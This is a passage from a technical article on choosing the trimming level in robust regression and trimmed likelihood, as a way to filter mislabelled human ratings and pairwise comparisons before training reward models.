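On the 47 stars of CYG OB1, T_h is smallest at h = 42, where it is 0.39 and the fit leaves out the four giants and one other star. But T_h is nearly as low at h = 44, at 0.49, and the slope changes from 2.80 at h = 42 to 0.70 at h = 44. It would be unwise to accept the minimum without looking at the whole curve and how the fit changes along it.

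A second dataset shows how a poor model can produce false outliers. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues regressed infant mortality in the US states and Washington, DC on income, physicians and population. T_h picked out six outliers, including Texas and California. When the researchers took the logarithm of the mortality rate and added the share of Black residents as an input, only Washington, DC remained an outlier. If a reward model lacks a feature that annotators care about, correct ratings could look like errors in the same way.

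The normality assumption is also a weakness for ratings, because scores on a bounded scale rarely have exactly normal errors. For a given departure from normality, T_h grows with the sample size. With 8,500 good ratings, an excess kurtosis of only −0.3 adds 32 to T_h. T_h could then be smallest at an h that includes some bad ratings, because their heavy tails would offset the light tails of the good ones.

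### Normality tests after trimming

The statistic T_h uses the constants 6 and 24, which are correct for a complete normal sample, and the good errors in the model above form such a sample. If all the errors in the data were normal, trimming would remove their tails and the constants would be wrong.

*Normality testing after outlier removal* (Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen, 2023) gives the constants for this second case. Dividing the residuals by the corrected noise scale and averaging their fourth powers gives 3 for complete normal data, 2.28 when LTS keeps the best 99% of the observations, and 1.35 when it keeps 95%. The constant that describes how much this average varies from sample to sample falls from 24 for complete data to 6.95 when LTS keeps 99%.

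Even light trimming can seriously distort a test that uses the standard constants. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen consider 400 clean normal observations from which an analyst removes about 1% after an ordinary least squares fit. A normality test based on the fourth moment, run at the 5% level with the standard constants, then wrongly rejects normality 98.9% of the time.

A correctly scaled test can still miss contamination if the fit discards too much. In simulations, Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen drew 20% of the errors from a wider normal distribution with a different mean. With 1,600 observations, the test detected the departure from normality at these rates:

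| Share discarded | Detection rate of the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 100% |

At 50% trimming, the test rejects barely more often than the 5% expected with clean data, because the middle of almost any smooth distribution looks roughly like the middle of a normal one. Passing the test after heavy trimming is therefore weak evidence that the chosen h is right.

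The two versions of the test can also help decide which correction to use. For the stars at h = 42, the version for trimmed tails gives 5.82, just below the 5% critical value of 5.99, while the standard version gives 0.39. This is mild evidence that the discarded stars are a separate group rather than the tails of the main one. The choice matters because the standard error of the slope is 0.48 under one model and 0.78 under the other.

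### Charge a price for every deletion

Riani, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Information Criteria for Outlier Detection Avoiding Arbitrary Significance Levels*, choose h with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians normally use to choose how many variables to include in a model. A closer fit raises the score, and each parameter lowers it by a penalty of log n.

Riani and colleagues treat each deleted observation as if it had a parameter of its own that fits it exactly. A deletion then costs log n, or 6.9 for 1,000 observations. The procedure is to fit the model at many values of h and pick the one with the largest value of

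BIC(h) = −n log[R_h / (h · c_h)] − (p + n − h) log n.

Here R_h is the sum of the kept squared residuals and p is the number of coefficients. The factor c_h is the variance of the middle h/n of a standard normal distribution and provides the usual noise correction.

They apply this to LTS and to the Forward Search, a method that begins with a small, robustly chosen group of observations. The Forward Search fits least squares to the group, then forms a new group, larger by one, from the observations with the smallest residuals. It repeats this until the group includes all the data. Any outliers tend to enter last.

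The criterion needs no cutoff and no normality test, but the price of a deletion turns out to be high. We can check this on the 1,000 ratings, measuring residuals in units of the good ratings' standard deviation and ignoring the constant term in p:

- With all 1,000 ratings, the residual variance is 4.19, and BIC is −1,432.
- With the 850 good ratings, the corrected variance is 1.92, which gives −653. The 150 deletions cost another 1,036, so BIC is −1,689.

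Keeping every rating, including the 150 bad ones, therefore scores best on the criterion. Trimming the bad ratings would score better only if they were at least about 47 points too high, instead of 40. With the same 15% of bad ratings, this threshold rises to about 58 points for 10,000 ratings and 73 points for 160,000, because the penalty for each deletion grows with log n.

Riani and colleagues prove that the chosen group contains no outliers in large enough samples. But they assume that the outliers move further away from the good data as n grows, which eventually becomes impossible on a bounded rating scale.

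Their simulations show the same effect. They used five coefficients and shifted 10% of the observations by a fixed number of standard deviations. The table gives the share of outliers found.

| Shift | LTS, n = 200 | LTS, n = 500 | Forward Search, n = 200 | Forward Search, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 44% | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 82% | 65% | 93% | 91% |
| 6 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

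At a shift of 4.5, both methods did worse with more data. At larger shifts, they found nearly all the bad observations and rarely flagged good ones. With 500 observations and a shift of 8, LTS wrongly flagged an average of 3.4 of the 450 good observations, and the Forward Search flagged 0.9. Most of that gap comes from the coarser grid of h values that Riani and colleagues used for LTS.

LTS did badly when Riani and colleagues raised the number of coefficients to 15. With 500 observations and outliers that also had extreme inputs, it typically found none of the outliers, while the Forward Search found them all. Without the extreme inputs, LTS never found more than four outliers until the shift reached 7.5. Riani and colleagues have no explanation for this. A shortage of clean random starts seems unlikely to be the cause, since about a fifth of their 1,000 starts should have been free of outliers,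 and using 10,000 starts hardly helped.

Plotting BIC against h is safer than automatically accepting the highest point. In the rating example, the curve has a smaller peak near h = 860, which is close to the right answer, before it dips and rises again towards h = 1,000.

### Put a cap on each residual

Meng and colleagues use a penalty too, but theirs applies directly to the sum of squares. Leaving aside their ridge term, they minimise

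½ · (sum of kept squared residuals) + μ · (number of trimmed observations).

For any candidate model, keeping an observation with residual r adds r²/2 to the objective, and trimming it adds μ. The method chooses the smaller of the two, so each observation contributes min(r²/2, μ). It therefore keeps observations with |r| below √(2μ) and trims those above.

The user no longer chooses h, but has to choose the residual size above which a rating is trimmed. Trimming at 2.5 standard deviations, for instance, means setting μ = (2.5σ)²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in good ratings. In the example σ is 8, so μ is 200 and the cutoff is 20 points. The fit then trims 149 bad ratings and 11 good ones.

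A wrong σ changes the result considerably. If the user assumes σ is 4, the cutoff falls to 10 points and the fit discards about 180 good ratings. If the user assumes it is 16, the cutoff is 40 points, and fewer than half of the bad ratings exceed it.

Without the ridge term, any solution that trims m observations is also the LTS fit for h = n − m. The penalty therefore changes only how we choose among the LTS fits.

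This is an improvement if the user knows more about the noise than about the share of bad labels, as may well be the case. If annotators rate some responses twice without seeing their earlier answers, the standard deviation of the differences, divided by √2, estimates the noise in a single rating. A few careless repeats would inflate it, so a robust measure of spread is preferable. The estimate would still be too low for this purpose if annotators differ from one another or the model leaves out something they care about, because both add to the residuals. The alternative is to estimate σ from a half-sample LTS fit, as in the index plot method, but that gives an inflated scale.

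### Try several levels and compare the answers

Many robust methods ask for an upper limit β on the share of corrupted data. If the true share α is no larger than β, the method guarantees an error of at most f(β), where f is a known increasing function. If α is larger than β, there is no guarantee, and the answer may be worthless. Raising β reduces that risk but also increases the error bound f(β).

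Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general way to convert such a method into one that needs no tight limit:

1. Take the highest share the method can tolerate and divide it repeatedly by a constant, to get a grid of levels.
2. Run the method at every level on the grid.
3. Accept a level if its estimate differs from the estimate at every higher level by no more than the sum of the two error bounds.
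4. Use the estimate from the lowest accepted level.

Suppose the aim is to estimate an average rating, and the error bound is 10β points. With 15% of the ratings bad, the runs might give these results:

| Assumed share β | Error bound | Estimate | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 61.0 | Yes |
| 20% | 2 | 60.0 | Yes |
| 10% | 1 | 63.5 | No: 3.5 from the estimate at 20%, limit 3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 66.0 | No: 6 from the estimate at 20%, limit 2.5 |

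The procedure returns 60.0. Its error is at most three times the bound at the lowest grid level at or above the true share of bad labels. Here that level is 20%, so the error is at most 6 points.

The proof uses α′, the lowest level that covers the true share. Every estimate at α′ or above is within its bound of the truth, so any two of them differ by at most the sum of their bounds. The procedure therefore accepts α′ and chooses either α′ or a lower level. If it chooses a lower level, the estimate there differs from the one at α′ by at most 2f(α′), since f is increasing. The estimate at α′ is within f(α′) of the truth, so the chosen estimate is within 3f(α′) of the truth. A more demanding computation reduces the factor from 3 to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can do better than 2 in general.

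With a finer grid, the loss from rounding up to the next level is small. If each level is the previous one divided by 1.1, going from 40% down to 1% takes about 40 runs.

The function f is hard to obtain for LTS because the user needs a number for the error at each trimming level, which depends on the noise, the inputs and the sample size. The breakdown point does not give this number. Jain and colleagues developed the conversion for estimating distributions and their parameters, and they leave regression for later work. The guarantee also applies to the estimate rather than the labels, and two runs can produce similar estimates while discarding different observations.

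Jain and colleagues also show that the problem can be impossible when the noise is unknown. Suppose 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 21. The good values might always be 0 and the rest corrupt, in which case the true mean is 0, or nothing might be corrupt, in which case the true mean is 2.1. A method cannot tell these cases apart from the data alone, but it could if it were also given either the noise or the corrupted share. In preference data, the 10% could be careless annotators or a minority with different tastes.

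### Trimming too little or too much

In the rating example, trimming too little harms the fitted model more than trimming too much. At h = 950, LTS has to keep at least 100 bad ratings, which raise its predictions by about 3.8 points. More data of the same quality would not reduce this error. At h = 750, LTS keeps only good ratings and has no systematic error. Its average prediction has a standard error of 0.38 points, compared with 0.27 for a fit to all 850 good ratings. Even at h = 500, the standard error is only 0.79 points, and a larger sample would reduce it.

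Trimming too much also harms the filtered dataset. At h = 750, raw LTS discards 100 good ratings along with the 150 bad ones, so its precision is 60%. At h = 500, precision falls to 30%. The good ratings it discards are the ones that agree least with the model, rather than a random sample. These losses are a strong reason to add a second step that restores the good ratings.

In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested the effect of a wrong guess. They corrupted 20% of their data and set each method's assumed share of corrupted data to values between 1% and 46%. The task was to estimate a mean with hundreds of dimensions, which is simpler than fitting a regression.

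Most of the methods gave nearly the same result whatever share they assumed. One exception, a method that uses gradient descent to find a weight for each data point, did worse when the assumed share was too low but was unaffected when it was too high. A method that prunes in rounds until the data pass a check for corruption did well at every assumed share, but when it was stopped early, guessing too low hurt its results.

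Two methods that delete a fixed share of the data had the opposite problem. In two of the four test settings, their error grew as the assumed share increased and eventually exceeded that of the ordinary mean. They also did worse at high assumed shares when the data contained no corruption.

Raw LTS resembles those two methods, while LTS with the 2.5s rule is closer to the method that prunes in rounds. It seems reasonable to expect a similar benefit from the rule, although Anderson and Phillips did not test LTS.

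For ratings with about 15% to 20% bad labels, the index plot method is probably the best default because it requires the least outside information and its inflated scale does little harm at that level. Plotting T_h and BIC over a range of h takes little extra work and can reveal a second plausible answer. Repeat ratings, if available, provide an independent check on s.

| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
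|---|---|---|
| Keep half, then restore within 2.5s | Roughly normal good errors and a cutoff | Bad labels approach half the data and inflate s, or their residuals are below the cutoff |
| Minimise T_h | Normal good errors, bad errors outside their range and a range of h to search | Good ratings are not normal, the model lacks an important input, or there is no gap between good and bad errors |
| Maximise BIC over h | Normal good errors, distant outliers and a reliable fit at each h | Bad labels are only moderately far off in a large dataset, or LTS has many coefficients to fit |
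| Penalise each deletion by μ | The noise scale of good ratings and a cutoff | The assumed noise scale is wrong |
| Compare runs at several levels | A numerical error bound for every level and a maximum share of bad labels | The noise is unknown, or no usable error bound exists, as is currently the case for LTS |

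## Applying the filter to ratings and pairwise comparisons

### Ratings on frozen features

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features. The last layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to give a score. If developers freeze the earlier layers and fit only the head to ratings, the problem is an ordinary linear regression, and LTS applies unchanged.

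The main difficulty is the number of features. Language models often produce thousands for each response, but random starts become impractical with far fewer. With 50 coefficients and 80% clean data, the search already needs about 323,000 starts. One option is to compress the features into about 20 principal components, the combinations that vary most across responses. Another is to start once from a fit to all the data and rely on the refitting steps.

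Some theory supports using a single start. Yuan and Liang (2020), in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming*, study observations that share one true mean but have different noise levels. If the algorithm keeps at least 80% of the data, each round halves the remaining error, apart from a term that depends on the noise at the 80th percentile. The noisiest fifth of the data doesn't affect the bound. They prove a similar result for linear regression when the inputs are well spread out.

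The bound is loose, however. For a single average with noise of 8 points at the 80th percentile, it allows a final error of 32 points, and more data doesn't reduce that limit. The shared mean is also a strong assumption. For example, an annotator who adds 40 points to every long answer gives ratings that don't scatter around the right value.

Features that rarely vary are a separate problem. The breakdown point given earlier assumed that any p clean observations determine the coefficients. Neykov and Müller, in *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, review a formula that drops this assumption. Let N be the largest number of observations that can still leave some coefficient, or combination of coefficients, undetermined. The breakdown point is then

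min(n − h + 1, h − N) / n.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rated responses are refusals and the model has a feature that marks them. The other 900 contain no information about that feature's coefficient, so N is at least 900. With h = 750, LTS could discard every refusal and leave the coefficient undetermined. The best choice is about h = 950, and even then the breakdown point is at most 5%. Users should therefore check how many observations inform each feature before they choose h.

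### One ranking for several losses

For comparisons, the natural input is the features of the response the annotator preferred minus those of the other response. Multiplying this difference by the head's coefficients gives the *signed margin* m, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's. If m is negative, the model scores the other response higher, contrary to the label.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded label has probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). There are several reasonable ways to measure how badly a label fits:

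- the squared error on the predicted probability, (1 − σ(m))²
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which standard reward-model training minimises
- the signed margin itself, where lower is worse.

Both losses fall steadily as m rises, so for a given fit all three measures put the comparisons in the same order. With the same h, they also discard the same comparisons, those whose labels disagree most with the model's predictions. The table shows five examples. Its last two columns give each comparison's pull on a refit, which is the rate at which its loss falls as its signed margin rises.

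| Signed margin | Probability of the label | Squared error | Logistic loss | Pull, squared error | Pull, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.223 | 0.450 |
| −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.302 | 0.798 | 0.272 | 0.550 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.776 | 2.127 | 0.185 | 0.881 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 5.007 | 0.013 | 0.993 |

The Pearson residual, which divides the error by its standard deviation under the model, also gives this order because its absolute value is e^(−m/2). Neykov and Müller use 3 as the benchmark for this residual in grouped data. For a single comparison, that benchmark would flag labels to which the model assigns a probability below 10%. Some of those labels will be clean, since the Bradley–Terry model gives contradictions a nonzero probability at every margin.

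Plain LTS on labels coded as +1 and −1 ranks the labels differently. Its squared residual is (1 − m)², which grows when a label agrees strongly with the model. A correct label at m = 5 has a squared residual of 16, and a contradicted label at m = −2 has 9, so the filter would discard the correct label first. Anyone who uses a standard LTS program on binary labels will have this problem.

### Why the refits differ

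Trimming from a given fit discards the same labels under either loss, but the losses produce different fits from the labels that remain. This is because, as the table shows, a label at m = −5 has the strongest pull of the five under the logistic loss but almost none under the squared error.

Suppose a model has a single feature. In 100 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 unit of it, and annotators preferred the response with more of it 80 times. In another 10 comparisons, the difference is 4 units, and three of the labels are clear-cut flips that remain because h is too high. Fitting only the first 100 comparisons gives a coefficient of 1.39. Fitting all 110 gives 0.82 with the logistic loss and 1.37 with the squared error.

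The squared error therefore protects against flips that trimming misses. But it isn't convex in the coefficients, so a refit can stop at a poor local minimum. It also gives almost no weight to correct labels that the current fit strongly contradicts, which makes it harder to recover from a bad start. The logistic loss is convex and easier to minimise. The signed margin is useful only for ranking, because scaling up the coefficients can raise the total without limit.

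### What breakdown means for a binary label

A single extreme rating can move a regression fit arbitrarily far, but a flipped binary label does a different kind of damage. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression model* that adding severe outliers to a dataset drives the coefficients of an ordinary logistic fit to zero, never to infinity. A reward model with all its coefficients at zero is useless because it assigns a probability of 50% to every label.

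We can see this by adding one bad comparison to the 100 comparisons above, with a label that favours the response with less of the feature:

| Feature difference in the bad comparison | Fitted coefficient | Probability of the bad label |
|---|---|---|
| no bad comparison | 1.39 | – |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.02% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 1,000 | −0.003 | 97% |

In the last row, the bad label fits better than any other label in the dataset. A filter that started from this fit would discard one of the 80 majority labels and keep the bad one. Differences this extreme can easily arise if a feature is a raw word count, so it makes sense to take the logarithm of such features or cap them first.

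Another option is to give less weight to comparisons with unusual features. Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, use such weights only for logistic regression, where earlier work has shown that they are needed. They warn that the weights can remove unusual observations that follow the main trend, which gives the remaining outliers more influence.

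Weighting also misses outliers that are only moderately unusual. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, simulated datasets of 100 observations with 5% contamination. Weighting cut the bias of the logistic fit from 1.40 to 0.08 when the outliers were distant, but did not reduce it when they were nearer (0.76 without weights and 0.79 with them).

The breakdown point is not very informative for binary data. Davies and Gather (2005) point out in *Breakdown and Groups* that an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 100% in logistic regression. In linear regression, a standard requirement rules out this estimator. If we add a linear function of the inputs to every response, the estimate has to shift by the same function. This requirement also leads to the 50% ceiling on the breakdown point, which doesn't apply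 to binary labels because they can't be shifted in this way.

Davies and Gather also give a less trivial example, an estimator that minimises the squared error on the predicted probability plus a small penalty on large margins. Its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, where k is the number of features and n is the number of observations. With 1,000 observations and 10 features, that is 99%. The coefficients stay finite even if an adversary replaces nearly all the data, but they would then describe the adversary's data. A high breakdown point is therefore no evidence that a filter for binary labels finds the bad ones.

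### Trimmed likelihood

Trimmed likelihood extends LTS to comparisons by replacing the squared residual with the logistic loss. The fit consists of the coefficients and the h comparisons that together give the smallest total loss. Neykov and Müller adapt the FAST-LTS algorithm to this problem, and the total loss again never rises between refitting steps.

The breakdown formula with N also holds for trimmed likelihood, but only for grouped data where every group has mixed outcomes. In preference data, a group would be one pair of responses judged by several annotators who didn't all agree. Vandev and Neykov state in *About Regression Estimators with High Breakdown Point* that their method can't cover single binary labels. The proof needs each group's loss to grow as the margin becomes extreme in either direction, but the loss for a single label falls towards zero in one direction. Preference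 datasets often have just one label per pair, and even when pairs have several labels, the theorem doesn't cover the unanimous ones, which are probably the most reliable.

Where the theorem does apply, trimming works as expected. Neykov and Müller took vaccination results for nine groups and replaced one group with u unsuccessful vaccinations. As u rose from 10 to 1,000, the average shift in the ordinary fit's coefficients grew from 0.15 to 1.11. The trimmed fit, which kept eight groups, shifted by only 0.07 throughout. With two bad groups, its shift grew from 0.07 to 0.67. This failure was expected, because the design allowed a breakdown point of at most 2/9, but it was gradual.

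The features also affect the breakdown point. In a toxicology dataset that Neykov and Müller analyse, 24 of the 46 usable observations had the same water hardness, which limits the breakdown point to 11/46, or 24%, for any h. In *Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models*, Müller and Schäfer show that the link between undetermined coefficients and breakdown doesn't hold for all nonlinear models, so we can't assume it for neural networks.

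### The guarantee for iterative trimming

A more useful result bounds the size of the error. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyse an algorithm that alternates between trimming and refitting. For single binary labels, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most of order

ε log(1/ε),

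where ε is the contamination fraction. No method can do better than order ε, so the result is close to the best possible. The expression equals 0.05 at 1% contamination, 0.15 at 5% and 0.28 at 15%, but an unspecified constant multiplies it, so these figures show only how the error grows.

The guarantee makes several assumptions:

- The adversary can see all the data and flip any share ε of the labels, but can't change the features.
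- The clean data follow the logistic model, with independent observations and features that rarely take extreme values.
- The true coefficients have a length of at most R, which the user supplies.
- The user also supplies ε, which must be below some small constant that the theorem doesn't specify.
- The number of observations is at least of order p/ε², where p is the number of features.

The algorithm starts once, with every coefficient at zero. At that point the model gives every label a probability of 50%, so the first choice of which labels to keep is arbitrary. LTS, by contrast, needed many starts to avoid bad local solutions. The difference comes from the assumptions that the adversary can't change the features and that extreme feature values are rare, which rule out a distant cluster of bad points that could pull the fit toward it.

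The proof first shows that the algorithm stops only where moving towards the true coefficients would barely improve the fit. It then shows that every such stopping point is close to the true coefficients. A bad label that is still in the kept group can't have a higher loss than any discarded clean label, or the algorithm would have swapped them. This limits how strongly the remaining bad labels can pull the estimate away from the true coefficients. The remaining clean labels still pull it towards them, because removing a small share of well-behaved data changes its averages very little.

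If the share of bad labels is unknown, the user can set ε to an upper limit on it. A dataset with 5% bad labels also satisfies the assumptions for ε = 10%, because the adversary may corrupt fewer labels than ε allows. A higher ε gives a larger error bound, but if ε is below the true share, there is no guarantee. The theorem requires ε to be "sufficiently small", so it may not cover the 15% to 20% that seems realistic for human comparisons. It also leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't provide the numerical error bound needed to compare several trimming levels with the procedure of Jain and colleagues.

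The same analysis gives a tighter error bound for ratings. With normal noise of standard deviation σ and a share ε of bad labels, the error is at most of order σε log(1/ε). The best earlier bound for iterative trimming was of order σ√ε, which shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) applies trimmed likelihood to preference comparisons, using the difference between the two responses' features as the input. The adversary can also change the features, so the algorithm removes suspicious feature values before it fits the model. The error is nearly proportional to ε if the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction, but this condition may be hard to meet in practice. For example, if both responses in almost every pair are polite, the data show little about how much annotators value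 politeness. Under weaker conditions, the bounds for the policy trained on the learned rewards grow with the square root or fourth root of ε, which is much worse when ε is small.

These results cover only linear rewards. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) use the same estimator in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* and write that they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression. A linear head on frozen features belongs to this family, but a neural reward model trained end to end doesn't.

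### When trimming makes the fit infinitely confident

Trimming has a side effect on comparisons that it doesn't have on ratings. Take the 100 comparisons again, in which 80 labels favour the response with more of the feature. Assume now that every label is clean and the true probability is 80%. The trimmed fit discards contradicted labels first, and the result depends heavily on h:

| Kept count h | Labels kept for and against | Coefficient | Fitted probability |
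|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 95 | 80 and 15 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 90 | 80 and 10 | 2.08 | 89% |
| 81 | 80 and 1 | 4.38 | 99% |
| 80 | 80 and 0 | no finite value | 100% |

At h = 80, all the kept labels agree. Any increase in the coefficient makes them more probable, so no finite value is best. In general, a logistic fit to comparisons has no finite solution if some set of coefficients gives every kept comparison a positive signed margin, which statisticians call separation. Doubling those coefficients doubles all the margins and lowers every loss, and we can repeat this forever. A program that fits by gradient descent will still return an answer, but the answer will depend on when the program stops.

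Trimming causes a milder problem for ratings than for pairwise comparisons. With ratings, it makes the estimated noise scale too small, but a correction factor can fix this. A logistic model of comparisons has no separate noise scale. The size of its coefficients also determines the predicted share of labels that contradict the scores, so removing contradictory labels inflates the coefficients.

Čížek shows that the distortion arises at every trimming level. In comparisons with a true margin of 2, clean labels agree with the scores 88% of the time. Each agreeing label pulls the fitted margin up by 0.12, and each contradicting label pulls it down by 0.88. The average pulls are 0.88 × 0.12 upwards and 0.12 × 0.88 downwards, so they cancel and the fitted margin stays at 2. If trimming removes the contradicting labels, only the upward pull remains.

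This is consistent with the guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues, which allows an error that grows with ε. In the table's example, trimming 1% of the labels moves the coefficient by 0.05, and trimming 5% moves it by 0.29. Light trimming does little harm, but the harm becomes serious as the trimming level approaches the share of labels that the model contradicts.

The trimmed fit has no finite solution once the number of trimmed comparisons, n − h, reaches the smallest number that any set of coefficients contradicts. Suppose the best model contradicts 20% of clean labels, and a random 15% of all labels are flipped. The model contradicts 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 29% of the recorded labels. Trimming 25% leaves few contradictions in the kept group, and trimming 29% leaves none, so the fit has no finite solution.

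The index plot method, the best default for ratings, therefore doesn't carry over to comparisons. It starts with h close to n/2, and a fit to the best half of the comparisons is always separated. This is because some set of coefficients always agrees with at least half the labels. If one set agrees with fewer than half, reversing all its signs gives a set that agrees with more than half.

Having many features makes the problem worse. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and the feature differences are linearly independent, some set of coefficients agrees with every label, including the flipped ones, so the data are separated before any trimming.

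Any rule that restores labels based on their probability also fails under separation. At h = 81 in the table, the model assigns a probability of about 1% to each of the 20 minority labels, so a 10% cutoff would flag all 20, even though all of them are clean.

### Keeping the fit finite

The simplest remedy is to trim fewer labels. A user can count the labels that the current fit contradicts and keep n − h well below that number. This takes little extra work, but it limits how many bad labels the fit can exclude.

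A ridge penalty is more general. It adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, which penalizes large coefficients and keeps the solution finite. In the example at h = 80, the true coefficient is 1.39, and the estimate is 3.18 with λ = 1 and 1.48 with λ = 10. The choice of λ therefore largely determines how extreme the predicted probabilities are.

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. Bad labels in the held-out part can distort this choice. Valdora and Agostinelli (2025), in *Robust Penalized Estimators for High–Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use a bounded loss for the held-out part, so no single observation can dominate. They tested their method on count data. For comparisons, the squared error on the predicted probability could serve as the bounded loss because it never exceeds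 1.

Awasthi and colleagues limit the length of the coefficient vector to R, which also rules out infinite coefficients. R can be infinite in their theorem for ratings but must be finite in their theorem for binary labels. If the kept labels are separated, the fitted vector has length R, so the user's choice of R sets the confidence just as λ does.

Čížek's remedy is symmetric trimming, which discards the comparisons with the largest predicted margins, whatever their labels. The upward and downward pulls on the estimate therefore still cancel, so it converges to the true value on clean data. He recommends keeping at least two thirds of the observations and suggests that three quarters is more realistic.

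Symmetric trimming doesn't work as a label filter by itself because it removes clear comparisons whether their labels are correct or flipped. It could provide a starting fit, and a second step could then flag the labels that contradict that fit. But the starting fit is imprecise. In Čížek's simulations on clean data, its mean squared error was 1.01, compared with 0.26 for ordinary logistic regression. Using the starting fit only to set weights for a second logistic fit reduced the error to 0.35 on clean data and kept it below 0.40 with either kind of outlier.

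Light trimming with a ridge penalty seems the most practical choice for a label filter. The ranking matters more than the exact size of the margins, and the penalty keeps the margins moderate enough for a probability cutoff to be meaningful.

### Why a neural reward model may leave nothing to trim

All these methods need residuals that show which labels are inconsistent with the rest. A large network trained on every label can fit the bad ones too. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss is an average of the loss against true labels and the loss against wrong ones, weighted by how often each occurs, so minimising it trains the model to reproduce errors. Once the network has memorised a flipped label, the signed margin is positive and the comparison looks correctly labelled.

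For ratings, a standard identity of least squares shows how quickly the evidence disappears:

training residual = (1 − leverage) × held-out residual.

An observation's held-out residual is the error the model would make on it if the observation were left out of the fit. Leverage ranges from 0 to 1 and averages p/n over a dataset with n observations and p features. Suppose a bad rating on a 0-to-4 scale has a held-out residual of 3 points and average leverage in a dataset of 5,000 ratings. With 50 features, its training residual is 2.97. With 4,096 features, it is only 0.54, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise. With 5,000 linearly independent features, every training residual is zero.

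The solution is to judge each label with a model that never saw it. A workable procedure for a neural reward model is as follows:

1. Take a language model that has not been trained on the preference labels, and compute the features of every response once. Features from a reward model trained on the same labels could already encode the errors.
2. Compress the features to a few dozen, without using the labels. Put them on a common scale and cap extreme values. For comparisons, take the difference between the two responses.
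3. Split the data into five or ten folds, with all the responses to a given prompt in the same fold. Otherwise, near-copies of a bad label could appear on both sides of the split.
4. For each fold, fit the head to the other folds, using LTS for ratings or lightly trimmed likelihood with a ridge penalty for comparisons.
5. Compute the residual or signed margin of every label in the held-out fold, and rank the labels within that fold. The fits can differ in confidence, so raw margins from different folds may not be comparable.
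6. Repeat with new random splits, and flag the labels that rank near the bottom in most of them.
7. Train the full reward model on the remaining data.

The fits still need trimming even though the residuals come from held-out data, because the other folds contain bad labels too. The extra computation is small, since the compute-intensive network runs only once per response and each fit involves only a few dozen coefficients.

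Compressing the features can remove an important input, and a model without that input produces false outliers, as in the infant mortality example. Using more features reduces this risk but requires more data and makes both separation and memorisation more likely.

An end-to-end network can also provide held-out residuals during its first pass through the data, if the program records the loss on each label just before the network trains on it. But early losses are not very informative, as in the DPO run that Song and colleagues tracked, so a later model that hadn't trained on the first labels would need to score them again.

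Held-out residuals don't help when bad labels agree with each other across folds. In the earlier medical example, an adversary flipped 100 of the topic's 150 labels. With five folds, each fit sees about 80 bad labels on that topic and 40 good ones. A model with enough features to learn a separate preference for the topic will learn the wrong one, and the filter will flag the good labels. A model with fewer features may have to apply the same preferences to every topic, so the 100 flipped labels could still have large residuals.

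## Label errors that lie close to the fitted trend

A filter based on residuals can only find labels that stand out from the fit, and many wrong labels don't. If an annotator adds a few points to every polished answer, the ratings are wrong but look ordinary. A slip on a close comparison looks just like a sincere choice. This problem remains even if the filter has the correct model and the best possible trimming level.

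### What a high breakdown point promises

A high breakdown point keeps an estimator's error bounded, but the bound can be large. If an adversary can shift the estimated slope by at most 5, the estimator has not broken down, even if the true slope is 1.

The maxbias measures the size of the error. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* defines it as the largest bias that a fixed share of contamination can cause. The breakdown point is the share at which the maxbias becomes infinite, so it doesn't measure how large the bias can be at smaller shares. The maxbias at those shares would be more useful for a label filter, but Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2014), in *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression*, point out that statisticians can calculate it only for some estimators and some distributions of the inputs.

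Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen prove one theorem about the LTS estimate and another about finding the bad observations. The first shows that the estimate stays bounded in large samples if there are enough good observations, the good errors are limited in size and the inputs vary enough. It doesn't restrict where the bad errors lie.

The second theorem bounds the share of observations that LTS puts in the wrong group. The bound is of the order of 1 divided by the smallest squared error among the bad observations, so it shrinks only if even the smallest bad error keeps growing with the dataset. If some bad errors stay moderate, the theorem implies only that the misclassified share is bounded, which is true of any share.

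### Ratings with a constant shift

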